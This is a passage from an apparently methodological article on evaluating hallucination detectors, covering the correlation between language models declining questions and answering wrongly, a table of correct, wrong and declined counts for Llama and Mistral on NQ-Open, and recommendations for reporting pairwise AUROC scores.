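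Suppose the backbone in the worked example has to answer the 200 questions it declined and gets 30 right. It would then be wrong on 85% of them, compared with 37.5% of the questions it chose to answer. Pan and colleagues convert such counts into a correlation between declining a question and getting it wrong, assuming that the two underlying tendencies have a joint normal distribution. The correlation here is about 0.64, while it would be 0 for a model that declined at random.

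In tests of the Refusal Index, five models answered SimpleQA questions under four prompts that encouraged different amounts of caution. Between the least and most cautious runs, the share of correct answers fell by an average of 80% of its mean value, and accuracy on answered questions rose by 49%. The reported average change in the Refusal Index was only 7%, partly because rises and falls cancelled out. Ignoring the direction of change, the average was about 18%, still much smaller than for the other measures.

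The second run could also help researchers compare detectors, because every backbone answers every question in it. Researchers could score detectors on those forced answers as well, although users would not normally see them.

### The three-way count

For each backbone, dataset and prompt, a paper should publish the number of correct, wrong and declined answers. Janiak and colleagues report enough to reconstruct these counts. The table shows them for the 3,610 NQ-Open questions, with the correct and wrong counts calculated from the judge's accuracy figures.

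| Backbone and prompt | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no worked examples | 1,560 | 1,911 | 139 |
| Llama, five worked examples | 1,054 | 1,864 | 692 |
| Mistral, no worked examples | 1,408 | 2,130 | 72 |
| Mistral, five worked examples | 1,292 | 2,201 | 117 |

If declined answers count as hallucinations, adding the examples to the prompt raises Llama's hallucination rate from 57% to 71%. But in the three-way count, wrong answers fall slightly and Llama declines about five times as often. None of the five examples shows a declined answer, so a researcher might not expect them to make Llama decline more often.

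Papers that test detectors should also report the AUROC for each of three pairs: wrong against correct, declined against correct, and wrong against declined. With those values and the counts of wrong, correct, and declined answers, readers can calculate the score under whichever rule suits their use. If a dataset contains requests that a model might refuse on policy grounds, the paper should also split the declined answers into refusals and abstentions.
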